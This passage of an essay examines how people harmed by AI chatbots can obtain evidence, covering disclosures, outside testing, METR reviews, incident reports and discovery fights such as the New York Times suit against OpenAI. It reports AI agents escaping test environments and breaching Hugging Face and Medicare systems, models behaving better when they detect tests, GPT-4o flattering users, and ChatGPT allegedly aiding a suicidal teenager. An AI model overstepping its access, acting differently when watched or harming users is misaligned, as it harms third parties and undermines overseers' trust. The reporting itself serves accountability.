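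The researchers gave a zero whenever they could not find enough public evidence, so the 11 companies that got one may still have protected their weights. They had promised to protect the weights, not to publish how, and publishing their defences could help thieves. Some of the 16 companies also largely don't develop models. The zeros do mean that the public can't tell a company that kept this promise from one that ignored it.

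In spring 2025, two leading developers released models without the usual safety documents. OpenAI never published a system card for GPT-4.1, and Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published information about its safety tests. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* points out that Google had promised the White House a report on every significant new public release. Some people replied that the promise set no deadline. Until Google published this information, outsiders could not tell whether it had tested the model for safety at all. A late document also makes it harder to work out which results the company had when it decided to launch.

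By late 2026 some developers were publishing much more, partly because of new legal duties. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has sections on how the company monitors its models, what its own assessment might have missed, and how it reviews a model before employees start using it. A blog post about the report's security findings, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), puts its length at 186 pages. The post also notes an embarrassing admission: for eleven months, Anthropic had failed to notice a gap in one of its classifiers, which are programs that screen for dangerous content. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz lists another, an instance of unmonitored AI agents with access to sensitive resources. (An agent is a model that carries out tasks by itself, for example by running programs or using websites.)

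The report would still be little help to most injured people. It is mainly about catastrophes, such as models acting against their developer's wishes or helping someone make biological weapons, rather than harms like a chatbot giving one person bad medical advice.

Even on catastrophic risks, outsiders can't check much of what developers publish. Ajeya Cotra works at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and reviews developers' safety claims. She writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies' claims about keeping control of their AI are "far too high-level and imprecise" for anyone to verify or disprove. She wants developers and their reviewers to publish far more of the underlying evidence, so that other scientists can draw their own conclusions. The same problem affects claims about everyday harm. Nobody can disprove a developer's claim that its chatbot is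 "safe for medical questions", but anybody with enough time could test a claim that it gives dangerous advice in fewer than one in 10,000 medical conversations.

### What testing from outside reveals

Most outside testers have only query access, which anyone with an account has. They can send a model inputs and read its outputs, but they can't see its weights, training data or internal records.

Outsiders can learn a good deal about the product by testing it. A tester can ask the question that led to an injury, reword it, and ask it many times, because a model may answer the same question differently each time. She can find out how easily users get past the filters. She can also ask a rival's chatbot the same question. If the rival reliably gives a safe answer, that is some evidence that a safer design was possible, which an injured person may have to show in a design-defect case.

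Outsiders can easily miss rare failures. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in one of every 10,000 medical conversations. A tester who tries 1,000 conversations has about a 10 percent chance of seeing a bad answer, and she would need about 30,000 to have a 95 percent chance. If users have a million medical conversations a day, about 100 of them will contain dangerous advice, and the developer can look for them in its logs.

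Some testers get more access than ordinary customers. In 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 by asking it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and took actions that affected real people and organizations. AISI published its findings in August. The model had internet access, and the safeguards that normally limit the use of Anthropic's general-release models in cyberattacks were off. The test therefore showed what the model might do if safeguards failed, but not how often a customer would see such behaviour.

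Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. Anthropic lists this as a limitation of its own assessment in its August report, since its models may notice tests more often than the company believes. An outsider with query access has even less chance of knowing when a model has noticed a test.

The biggest gap in outside testing is that it can't show what the developer knew. A tester who finds the one-in-10,000 failure would get the same result whether the developer never tested medical advice, found the problem and launched anyway, or tested carefully and missed it. A court might call the developer careless in the first two cases but not in the last.

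Testing can still help show what the developer should have known. If a student with a free account finds the problem in an afternoon, a careful developer would probably have found it too. This argument is weaker when the tester starts from a known accident, because she already knows which question to ask, while the developer had to guess before launch which of countless questions would cause trouble.

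### When the model changes or disappears

The tester also has to test the same version of the model that people used. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model flatter users and agree with them too readily. Transformer notes that OpenAI's own tests had missed the problem. The company withdrew the update within days. Someone who had acted on that version's advice could not expect to get the same answer by asking the same question a week later.

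The public noticed that change, but a developer can make others without announcing them. It can adjust a filter or rewrite the instructions it adds to every conversation while the model's name stays the same. A safe answer in June therefore doesn't prove that users were getting safe answers in March. Developers often offer a fixed, dated version of a model through a programming interface. But the app may have been running a different version with different instructions, and developers eventually retire old versions.

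Once a model changes, only the developer can run the version that did the harm, and only if it kept a copy. The injured person may have saved her conversation. That would prove what the model told her, but not how often it told other people the same thing or whether a different design would have prevented the harm. The best substitute for running the old version is a record from someone who happened to test it before the change.

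If a model's weights can be downloaded, testers with a copy from launch day can run that same version later, as often as they can afford and without the developer's permission. They can also retrain it to see whether a cheap fix would have stopped the dangerous answers, which they usually can't do with query access alone.

She still has to find out which copy caused the injury. Another company may have retrained the model, added its own instructions and put the result in an app under a different name. Developers that release weights don't always disclose much else. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba released the weights of the flagship models that Wan and colleagues assessed, but they averaged 30 points, below the average for all 13 companies. IBM and AI21 Labs, which also released weights, averaged 81.

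### Reviewers whom the developer lets in

A developer can show its private evidence to outside reviewers and let them publish their conclusions. In October 2026, METR published a review of the section of Anthropic's August report on misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic had claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess, but mainly because they thought the models were not capable enough to cause such harm, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or training would prevent it. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

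They had read Anthropic's internal version, which contained examples that the company withheld from the public. Those examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read the whole public version would therefore have formed too favourable a view of that monitoring. This is unusually direct evidence of how much it can matter that outsiders know less than the company, because it concerns two versions of the same document.

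Jurkovic and colleagues based their review solely on Anthropic's internal report, so they could not have known about anything that Anthropic's staff had left out of it. Anthropic also had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. The reviewers state that it redacted nothing and that their conclusions did not change during the company's check before publication.

Reviewers can also catch mistakes. Anthropic argued in an earlier report, from February 2026, that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its Claude Opus 4.6 model automating research. METR (2026) found that the company's survey of its own staff was weak evidence for this, and that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model, but would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone.

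Reviewers who see more private information may be able to publish less of it. Anthropic gave METR extensive private data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which looked at how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, explaining that it could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that they rested partly on redacted material.

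METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold Anthropic had set. Readers have to rely heavily on METR's judgment to know how clear-cut these conclusions are.

Heavy redaction is avoidable. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot review early in 2026. METR states in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that, apart from cases it points out, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

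These reviews come too late to help customers choose a model. METR published its reviews of the August report in October and November, months after Anthropic had the models. The reviews also cover only companies that agreed to be reviewed. Outsiders find a company's refusal as hard to interpret as its silence about test results.

### What comes out after an incident

Developers sometimes report that their own models have done something wrong. By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to *Fortune*'s *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

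Incident reports can help show what a developer knew. In July, OpenAI disclosed that a group of its agents had escaped from a testing area and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. After a disclosure like this, a company can't easily claim in a later lawsuit that it had no idea its agents could break into other people's computers.

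In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (*Information Age*, 2026) reports that the government was not told until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". A national government has security staff and can demand answers from a company. If it can go months without knowing that an AI agent got into one of its systems, an ordinary person whose records a model has exposed is unlikely to find out without being told.

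A developer may not know about its own incidents either. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during tests. It found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts (records of what the models did). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed some transcripts, which staff found in August while collecting material for METR. Those transcripts showed a fourth case, from January. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found no other cases as serious.

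Without METR's request, the fourth case might have stayed hidden longer. The case also shows why a count of incidents is a poor measure of safety. A developer that searches millions of transcripts will probably find more incidents than one that searches none, and will look worse if it publishes them. OpenAI's 19 cases would be easier to interpret if outsiders knew how many tasks its agents had performed and how thoroughly the company had searched.

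The developer also gets to explain the incident first. All four of Anthropic's cases happened because a misconfiguration had connected the models to the real internet, although they had been told they were in a simulation. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts the critic Nathan Calvin's complaint about how the company described such incidents to Congress. The company had written that they were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration, not as evidence that the models had misaligned goals. It later walked the letter back, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed it could have handled the matter better.

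### What employees can tell

None of these sources gives a full account of the decision to release. Only someone who was there can report, for example, that an engineer asked for two more weeks of testing and a manager refused. An employee can also tell an injured person's lawyers which documents to ask for. But her account may be incomplete or biased by a grievance, and she risks her job by giving it.

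On 1 October 2026 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organization. OpenAI said in its first statement that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports*, 2026). It did not say what the information was.

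The researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, gave a different account in a public letter and in posts online. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which was then investigating the Hugging Face break-in for OpenAI. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable, and the letter said he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

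Both accounts could be partly true. An employee can share safety information in good faith and still break a rule about how to share it, and a company can enforce a reasonable rule more strictly against people who have annoyed it. To decide, an outsider would need to see the messages, the policy and how OpenAI had treated similar cases. OpenAI may have good reasons to keep personnel matters private, but without that information the public can't judge this dispute, and it can't judge a release for much the same reason.

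The three researchers wrote that they feared the way OpenAI had communicated about the dismissals had made staff less willing to disagree openly about safety. That could happen whatever the company's real reasons were. An employee who has just seen three colleagues lose their jobs, and who isn't sure what she may tell a reviewer, has good reason to say less.

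## Getting evidence from a developer in court

Once a suit is under way, an injured person can use discovery to demand the developer's records, and her lawyers can question its staff under oath. But the developer can object to each demand, and she then has to persuade a judge to overrule the objection.

*Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) examines disputes over evidence in lawsuits about AI and older automated systems. In the cases it covers, access to evidence often decided whether a claim could proceed. When court-ordered disclosure revealed clear flaws, the case often settled. The researchers started from cases they knew, a casebook and the news, then followed citations, so their collection is better evidence of how companies resist disclosure than of how often they succeed.

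### Why access is hard to justify

In a US federal court, a judge can dismiss a complaint before discovery begins if it doesn't contain enough facts to make the claim plausible. In discovery, each side can demand evidence that is relevant to the case and proportional to its needs, so a judge can refuse a request that would cost too much for what it is likely to reveal.

Suppose a chatbot tells a woman that she can safely take two medicines together, and the combination puts her in hospital. She asks the developer for the results of its tests on questions about medicines. The developer replies that she has given no reason to think the results would help her case, and that they are confidential anyway. A bad result would be her best reason, but she can't cite one because she hasn't seen the results. Cen and colleagues call this the privatization of proof, where a private company controls the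 evidence and can demand that anyone who wants it justify the request, while withholding the facts they would need to do so.

Facts from outside the company are sometimes enough for a lawsuit to go ahead, which lets the plaintiff seek the company's internal evidence. Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software screens job applicants for employers, after more than 100 unsuccessful applications. He alleged that the software discriminated by race, age and disability. He couldn't see how it worked, but one rejection had arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In July 2024 the judge found that the speed and pattern of the rejections made his claim plausible, and let the main part of the case go ahead. The woman in the example could do something similar if she saved her conversation and can show that the chatbot repeats the mistake.

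A lawsuit can take years to reach discovery. Tawainna Anderson sued TikTok after her ten-year-old daughter died attempting a "Blackout Challenge" that the app had recommended to her. A court dismissed the case in 2022 under a law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. An appeals court revived it in 2024, but Cen and colleagues report that discovery had still not begun in 2026.

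### When a company says its descriptions and studies are enough

The best-documented disputes over access come from criminal trials involving TrueAllele, a program that analyses samples containing several people's DNA. It estimates how much better a sample fits the theory that it contains a suspect's DNA than the theory that it doesn't. Defendants wanted the source code, the instructions that make up the program, so that their experts could check it for mistakes. The program's maker, Cybergenetics, said the code was a trade secret. Cen and colleagues found 24 proceedings with disputes over the code, and courts refused to order disclosure in 21 of them. Courts applied different legal standards for admitting scientific evidence, but the choice of standard made little difference to the result.

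In *People v. Superior Court (Chubbs)*, in 2015, a California appeals court overturned a trial judge's order to hand over TrueAllele's code. It reasoned that the defence already understood the program's method from patents and published articles, which weakened its claim to need the code. The court also thought that existing studies and expert testimony were enough to judge the program's reliability. Most of that evidence came from TrueAllele's developer, Mark Perlin, who had a financial interest in the program and testified for the prosecution.

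In 2021 a New Jersey appeals court reached the opposite conclusion in *State v. Pickett*. It noted that Cybergenetics or law enforcement had carried out 35 of the 36 validation studies, and that Perlin had written six of the seven peer-reviewed ones. All the studies the prosecution cited predated the version of the program used in the case. Many other courts had accepted TrueAllele, but they had relied on much the same evidence, so the court gave their agreement little weight.

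Pickett's lawyers could also point to a similar program called FST. A federal court had ordered its source code disclosed in 2016, and an audit found that the program left out some locations in the DNA that carried only weak information. Nobody could have learned this from the description of its method. According to Cen and colleagues, leaving out these locations was later shown to make the program overestimate the likelihood of guilt.

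In all three cases in which courts granted access to TrueAllele's code, the defence argued that independent reviewers had found errors in comparable software by examining its code. This was thus the most persuasive argument for access. If the same is true for chatbots, the first person to get a developer's test records may make it much easier for people suing other developers to get similar records.

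We can't infer from the 21 refusals how often an injured person would fail to get evidence from a developer they are suing. TrueAllele's maker was not a party to the criminal cases, and courts protect outsiders more than they protect a company being sued. But the reasoning in *Chubbs* could easily come up in a suit over a chatbot. A developer might say in a system card that a filter blocks dangerous medical advice. That description would fit a filter that blocks any answer it rates as more than 50 percent likely to be dangerous. It would also fit one that blocks only answers rated above 95 percent, which would let many more dangerous answers through.

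Even a sound study may not answer the question in the case. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use COMPAS, a program that predicts whether offenders will commit more crimes, without making its owner disclose how it weighed each factor. The court relied partly on a New York study, although nobody had completed one on people in Wisconsin. It did require the scores to come with a written warning about such limits. A developer could make the same mistake by citing tests of its chatbot on healthy adults in a case about a sick teenager.

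Judges sometimes accept the company's word. Mobley asked for the data that Workday had used to check one of its tools for bias. Workday replied that the tool was "an algorithm, not a model", so no such data existed. The court accepted this answer, even though Mobley's lawyers pointed to Workday's own fact sheet, which mentioned statistical tests for bias in that tool. Cen and colleagues worry that rulings like this encourage companies not to test, which would add to the incentive that Wagner described for makers of chemicals.

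### When a company says a person made the decision

A company can also argue that its software played no real part in the harm, so nobody needs to examine it. UnitedHealth, a US health insurer, did this in *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*. The company's nH Predict tool estimates how much care older patients need after they leave hospital. Patients and their families allege that UnitedHealth used the tool to refuse care that doctors thought necessary. UnitedHealth says the tool is only a guide and that physicians make the decisions.

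The families used this defence against UnitedHealth. The company's policy documents had promised that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions, so it had broken its contract if the tool was making them instead. The families' complaint alleges that UnitedHealth set targets to keep nursing-home stays within 1 percent of the days the tool predicted, and disciplined or fired employees who departed from the predictions. If that is true, a doctor's signature on a refusal is weak evidence that the doctor made the decision.

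In August 2025 UnitedHealth asked the court to split discovery into two stages. The first would cover only whether the tool had replaced physicians in the named patients' cases. The families would have had to answer that question without records of how often physicians overrode the tool for other patients. The judge refused, partly because the families might then have to go through discovery twice. The families could get documents about how the tool worked and whether the company meant it to replace physicians' judgment, but not the tool's data, rules or source code.

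That may be a reasonable compromise. An email telling staff to follow the tool would be better evidence of who made the decisions than thousands of lines of code. The families may still need the data to find out how often the tool was wrong. Cen and colleagues cite public reports of an error rate of about 90 percent, but they also cite the complaint's figure that only 0.2 percent of policyholders appeal. If the error rate comes from appeals, it could be very different from the rate for policyholders who didn't appeal.

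### Trade secrets and the cost of searching

Other objections concern the harm or expense that disclosure would cause the company, whatever the evidence might prove. AI developers often say that rivals could copy what they disclose. Meta, for example, said it withheld the mix of data behind its Llama 2 model "for competitive reasons". Workday argued that rules protecting a client's dealings with its lawyers covered its internal bias audits, and even the data in them, because its lawyers had directed the audits. The court asked for further argument. If courts accept this claim, developers will have a reason to have lawyers direct their most revealing tests.

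A company can also object that a search would take too much work. The opponent usually can't check this, because only the company knows how it stores its data. When other parties sought records from a fraud-detection system at Michigan's unemployment agency, the agency proposed opening each record on a screen, printing every page and scanning the printouts. The lawyers seeking the records said a single database query could retrieve them. The judge wanted to hear from technical staff on both sides, but made clear that the agency could not use its control of the data to insist on the most burdensome method.

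In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a copyright suit by authors, the court refused to order disclosure of some raw data partly because a Meta research paper described it as "massive compared to the datasets actually used". Meta had written that sentence to explain how it chose good training examples, long before anyone asked what a search would cost. A Meta representative also testified that the company could not find more details about what it had downloaded from a library of pirated books. Logs of those downloads turned up in April 2025. Meta won the main ruling that June, and the court allowed more discovery in November after the plaintiffs found leads to other records. Evidence that emerges this late may not help the people who asked for it.

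### *The New York Times* and OpenAI

On 27 December 2023 *The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft for training AI models on its articles without permission. Other news publishers later joined the litigation. They allege copyright infringement, but an injured person would need much of the same evidence, including logs of what the chatbot told other users. Copyright cases are also far more common than injury cases. *Visible to the Court* (Yu and Hutson, 2026) sorted 469 US federal court opinions on AI by topic and found that about 29 percent concerned intellectual property and 8 percent concerned negligent or intentional harm.

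The *Times* asked for evidence about the training data in February 2024. At a hearing that September, OpenAI said it had no tools to search the data efficiently. It offered the publishers a "sandbox", a tightly controlled computer system where their experts could search the data themselves. OpenAI set up two virtual machines (simulated computers) for this on its own equipment.

The publishers spent more than 150 hours searching. They say OpenAI engineers erased the publishers' programs and results from one of the machines on 14 November 2024. OpenAI recovered much of the data but not the folder structure or file names, so the publishers couldn't rely on it to trace where their articles had gone. OpenAI blamed improper handling of the sandbox. Either way, the publishers lost work because it was on a machine OpenAI controlled.

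The publishers argued that OpenAI was better placed to search its own data. OpenAI objected to what it counted as nearly 500 million requests to admit or deny facts. The two sides later agreed on a search for the publishers' web addresses and six-word sequences from their articles. This method can miss paraphrases, short quotations and copies on other websites.

By then the publishers and OpenAI were also fighting over ChatGPT's logs. The publishers say they learned on 15 November 2024 that OpenAI had not kept all of the logs since the suit began. In May 2025 the magistrate judge, Ona Wang, ordered OpenAI to keep logs it would otherwise delete, including chats that users had deleted themselves. OpenAI objected that this violated users' privacy, but the district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld the order in June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data*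 (2025), he thought it fair to infer that some users would delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright. OpenAI's general duty to keep new logs ended on 26 September 2025, but it had to keep those it had already saved.

The publishers had first asked for 1.4 billion logs, according to the law firm Anderson Kill, and the dispute narrowed to a sample of 20 million. OpenAI wanted to search the sample itself and hand over only the relevant conversations. In a letter that Willison (2025) quotes, it told the judge that courts don't let people who sue Google go through the private emails of tens of millions of Gmail users. eWeek's *OpenAI Ordered to Hand Over 20M ChatGPT Logs* reports that OpenAI also argued that 99.99 percent of the logs had nothing to do with the case.

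Even if that figure were right, 2,000 conversations (0.01 percent of 20 million) would be relevant. The publishers also needed a way to check how OpenAI had decided which conversations were relevant. Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample with identifying details removed, and Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026.

In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) explains that the logs predate a filter OpenAI added to stop ChatGPT from repeating copyrighted books and articles. Only old logs could show how the product behaved without the filter. An injured person would need old logs for the same reason if the developer had fixed the chatbot after the injury.

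Wang also found that Vincent Monaco, whom OpenAI had chosen to testify on its behalf, had not been properly prepared. She said his answers and the lawyers' objections had "impeded, delayed and frustrated the fair examination of OpenAI" (quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026). She put off deciding an earlier request to penalize the company, and Monaco had to testify again in April.

On 9 July 2026 the News Plaintiffs (2026) asked the court for sanctions, which are penalties for misconduct in a lawsuit. They alleged that Monaco's second round of testimony showed that OpenAI had searched both its training data and its logs, while telling the court for two years that it couldn't. They also accused it of deleting billions of conversations or making them unsearchable by compressing them, even after the order to preserve them. A lawyer for some of the newspapers accused OpenAI of "hiding and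 destroying evidence" (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*).

The publishers asked for five things:

1. OpenAI may not rely on the sample of 20 million logs.
2. The court should find that the full logs show, or would have shown, substantial and systematic use and copying of the publishers' work in ChatGPT's answers.
3. OpenAI may not argue otherwise.
4. The judge should tell the jury that these findings bind it.
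5. OpenAI should pay the lawyers' and experts' fees for getting the withheld evidence.

OpenAI replied in August that the publishers were trying to "rewrite history" and to win without proving their case. It defended its own efforts, on which it said it had spent hundreds of hours and millions of dollars (MLex, *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'*, 2026). The court does not appear to have ruled on the request. As of November, Stein had not yet decided whether training on copyrighted work is legal (Hendrix, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, 2026).

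The publishers' account is that OpenAI misled the court for two years about what it could search, and that nobody found out until the court made its witness testify a second time. OpenAI's account is that the two sides honestly disagreed about how its computers work. Very few people could have afforded the dispute, whichever account is right. By the publishers' count, there were at least 14 motions, 11 hearings and six settlement conferences before they requested sanctions. In the example with poor evidence, the whole suit cost $0.6 million, which would pay for only a small part of a dispute like this one.

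### What the developer has and the injured person lacks

The publishers had large law firms and knew exactly which articles to search for. Most people who sue a developer will be worse off. Cen and colleagues list seven things that AI companies usually have and their opponents usually lack:

1. **The model.** The developer can run any version it has kept and examine the weights.
2. **Data.** This includes the training data, the ratings that people gave to the model's answers, and the test questions.
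3. **Documentation.** Internal records can explain why the developer chose one design over another.
4. **Logs.** These show how people used the model after release and how it answered.
5. **Expertise.** The developer employs people who know what to ask for and can spot a misleading technical claim.
6. **Computing power.** Testing a model thousands of times, or retraining it to try out a fix, can be expensive.
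7. **Infrastructure.** The developer has software for searching its logs and running tests, and an outsider may have to build her own.

The last three get less attention in debates about disclosure, but evidence may be useless without them. In a suit over software that rated teachers in Houston, the teachers' expert got far more access to the code than any teacher had, but still couldn't reproduce the scores. Each teacher's score depended on data about all the other teachers and their students.

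One kind of access can sometimes replace another. If the woman with the two medicines can't get the logs, she could learn something similar by running the same version of the chatbot thousands of times, provided she has the computing power and knows roughly what users asked. If she can't run the old version, the developer's own test reports may be enough. But outside testing can't replace internal records as evidence of what the developer knew.

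### A test for deciding what to disclose

Cen and colleagues propose a three-part test that judges could use to settle these disputes. It draws on rules that US courts already apply.

The judge first compares the evidence each side has. The request fails if the injured person can already prove her claim, or if she couldn't prove it even with everything the developer has. The woman who took the two medicines has a chatbot account and her conversation with the chatbot. If she sues for negligence, she can't yet prove carelessness because she can't show which tests the developer ran. The developer's files might let her prove it.

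The test makes more sense if the judge asks whether files of this kind could prove a claim of this kind, whatever these files turn out to contain. Taken literally, "might" would require the judge to refuse her request if the files show careful testing, because she would then lose even with full access. But the judge can't know what the files show before someone reads them.

Next, the judge works out the minimum access that would let her reproduce the elements of her claim, and compares her request with it. The request passes if

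benefit of requested access ÷ risk of requested access ≥ benefit of minimum access ÷ risk of minimum access.

The benefit is what the plaintiff would have to spend to get the equivalent of that access on her own. The risk is the loss the developer could suffer from granting access, multiplied by the probability of that loss. For a negligence claim, the minimum access might be the developer's reports on its pre-release tests of medical questions. If repeating those tests would cost her $400,000, and sharing the reports carried a 1 percent chance of leaking secrets worth $10 million, the benefit would be $400,000 and the risk $100,000. These figures and the others below are invented.

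| Access | Benefit | Risk | Ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test reports (the minimum) | $400,000 | $100,000 | 4 | Passes |
| Test reports and a sample of medical conversations with names removed | $1m | $200,000 | 5 | Passes |
| Test reports and the code for the safety filters | $600,000 | $400,000 | 1.5 | Fails |
| Test reports and the model's weights | about $100m | about $10m | about 10 | Passes |

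If the request passes, the developer can propose an alternative in the third step. It might offer to let a neutral expert search the conversations and report how many contained the same mistake. The judge may accept the alternative only if it is just as useful as the original request for proving the plaintiff's claim and has at least as good a ratio of benefit to risk. A developer that is unwilling to disclose something could instead let the jury assume that the missing evidence would have hurt its case.

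The figures for the weights show why the calculation is hard to trust. The calculated benefit is enormous because training a comparable model might cost the plaintiff $100 million, but she would learn almost nothing from the weights about whether the developer had been careful. Cen and colleagues expect requests for weights usually to fail, but their definition of benefit doesn't guarantee that result. A judge could instead ask how much the weights would improve her chance of winning. Cen and colleagues chose not to use that measure because nobody can know the chance in advance. Staff messages raise the opposite difficulty, since she couldn't recreate them however much she spent.

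Estimating the risk is no easier, and most of the information for it comes from the developer. If the developer persuaded the judge that the sample of conversations carried a risk of $400,000 instead of $200,000, the ratio would fall to 2.5 and the request would fail. The formula also counts only the risk to the developer. If someone recognized a user from a leaked conversation about an illness, the user would suffer much of the harm.

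The choice of minimum access can matter more than any of these numbers. Suppose the judge decided that the woman only needs to reproduce the chatbot's dangerous answer. Anyone with an account can try that, at almost no risk to the developer. If that access had a benefit of $50,000 and a risk of $1,000, every request in the table would have to beat a ratio of 50, and all of them would fail. In any negligence case, the judge therefore has to include evidence of the developer's conduct in the minimum access.

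Courts probably won't put dollar figures on any of this, and Cen and colleagues don't insist on them. A judge could still follow the steps in order. Under them, a developer can't end the argument by calling something confidential. It has to explain how disclosure would hurt it, or offer something that would serve the injured person equally well.

### Protecting secrets and users

Developers have good reasons to keep some evidence confidential. A rival could save years of work by reading how a developer trained its model, and a criminal who knew exactly how a filter worked could get around it more easily. Anyone who stole the weights would have the whole model. Logs contain private and possibly sensitive conversations of people who have nothing to do with the lawsuit.

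Courts usually protect sensitive evidence through a protective order, which limits who can see it and what they can do with it. A judge might let the injured person's lawyers and experts read test reports but forbid them to share the reports with anyone else. In the *New York Times* case, PYMNTS reports, Wang wrote that sensitive material had "multiple layers of protection". OpenAI had to remove identifying details, and a strict confidentiality order covered the rest.

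It is hard to remove enough detail from chat logs to protect users while keeping the logs useful. A conversation that mentions a rare illness, a small town and a job may identify someone without giving a name. Anderson Kill notes that it is unclear how well OpenAI's process for removing details worked. The publishers complain that OpenAI removed so much that the logs became unusable. In the case of the woman with the two medicines, names and addresses could be removed, but the drug names and the users' ages would have to stay.

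For weights, source code and old versions of a model, supervised access is often safer than handing over a copy, because an expert can run tests on the developer's machines and take away only the results. But the terms have to let the expert do the work. In *Pickett*, Cybergenetics offered to let the defence inspect its code at the prosecutor's office, under video surveillance, with no electronic devices and only handwritten notes. The reviewer would have needed $3 million of insurance and faced an automatic $1 million penalty for a breach. The court found that these terms made a meaningful review impossible and instead ordered disclosure under a protective order. Given the deletions in the OpenAI sandbox, an expert would also be wise to insist on backups that the developer can't erase.

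A protective order can give one injured person the evidence she needs while keeping it from everyone else. In the public copy of the sanctions motion against OpenAI, the passages describing what Monaco admitted about the company's searches are blacked out. If a developer hands over damaging test results under such an order and then settles, the next person its chatbot harms may have to fight for the same documents. Pickett's lawyers, by contrast, could use the audit of FST because its findings had become public.

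## The lawsuits over ChatGPT

Since August 2025, dozens of users and families have sued OpenAI over injuries and deaths that they blame on ChatGPT. Many of the suits concern GPT-4o, the model OpenAI launched in May 2024. The suits are a good test of the argument because each plaintiff had to write her complaint, the document that starts a lawsuit, from what she could find outside the company. The claims below that come from the complaints are allegations. OpenAI disputes many of them, and no court has yet decided whether they are true.

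### What the Raine family found on their son's devices

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August and later expanded their claims. In the *First Amended Complaint*, the family's lawyers at Edelson PC accuse OpenAI of selling a defective product, failing to warn about it and being negligent.

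The family's best evidence is Adam's conversations with ChatGPT, which his parents found when they searched his devices after his death. Without that search, the lawyers write, OpenAI's role "would have remained hidden forever". By their account, Adam started using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024 and was telling it about suicidal thoughts by December. It sometimes gave him crisis resources, but it also discussed methods of suicide in detail, advised him not to confide in his mother for the time being, and offered to help him write a note to his parents.

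The Raines didn't need OpenAI's help to show any of this. Their lawyers could also get some evidence that a safer design was possible by using ChatGPT themselves. It refuses to supply the full text of a copyrighted book, so OpenAI could evidently make it refuse some requests. The comparison isn't perfect, because software can recognize a request for a named book more easily than it can recognize a suicidal user who gives another reason for asking.

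The lawyers add that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90 percent confidence. They present these scores as a record of what OpenAI's systems detected at the time. But OpenAI also offers moderation software to outside programmers, so anyone with a copy of the chats could produce similar scores. Such scores would show that OpenAI had a tool that could spot the danger, but not whether any employee saw a warning about Adam. The software gave a risk score of zero to a photograph from his last night that should have caused alarm. The zero score helps the family argue that the safeguards were poor, but makes it harder to argue that OpenAI ignored a clear warning about that photograph.

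Other families may never learn that they have a claim. The complaint quotes a September 2025 interview in which Altman estimated that about 1,500 people a week had probably talked to ChatGPT about suicide and still died. He was not estimating how many deaths ChatGPT caused, and it may have had nothing to do with most of them. But a family that can't open the user's account can't check, because the only other copy of the conversation is in OpenAI's logs.

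### What OpenAI had already published

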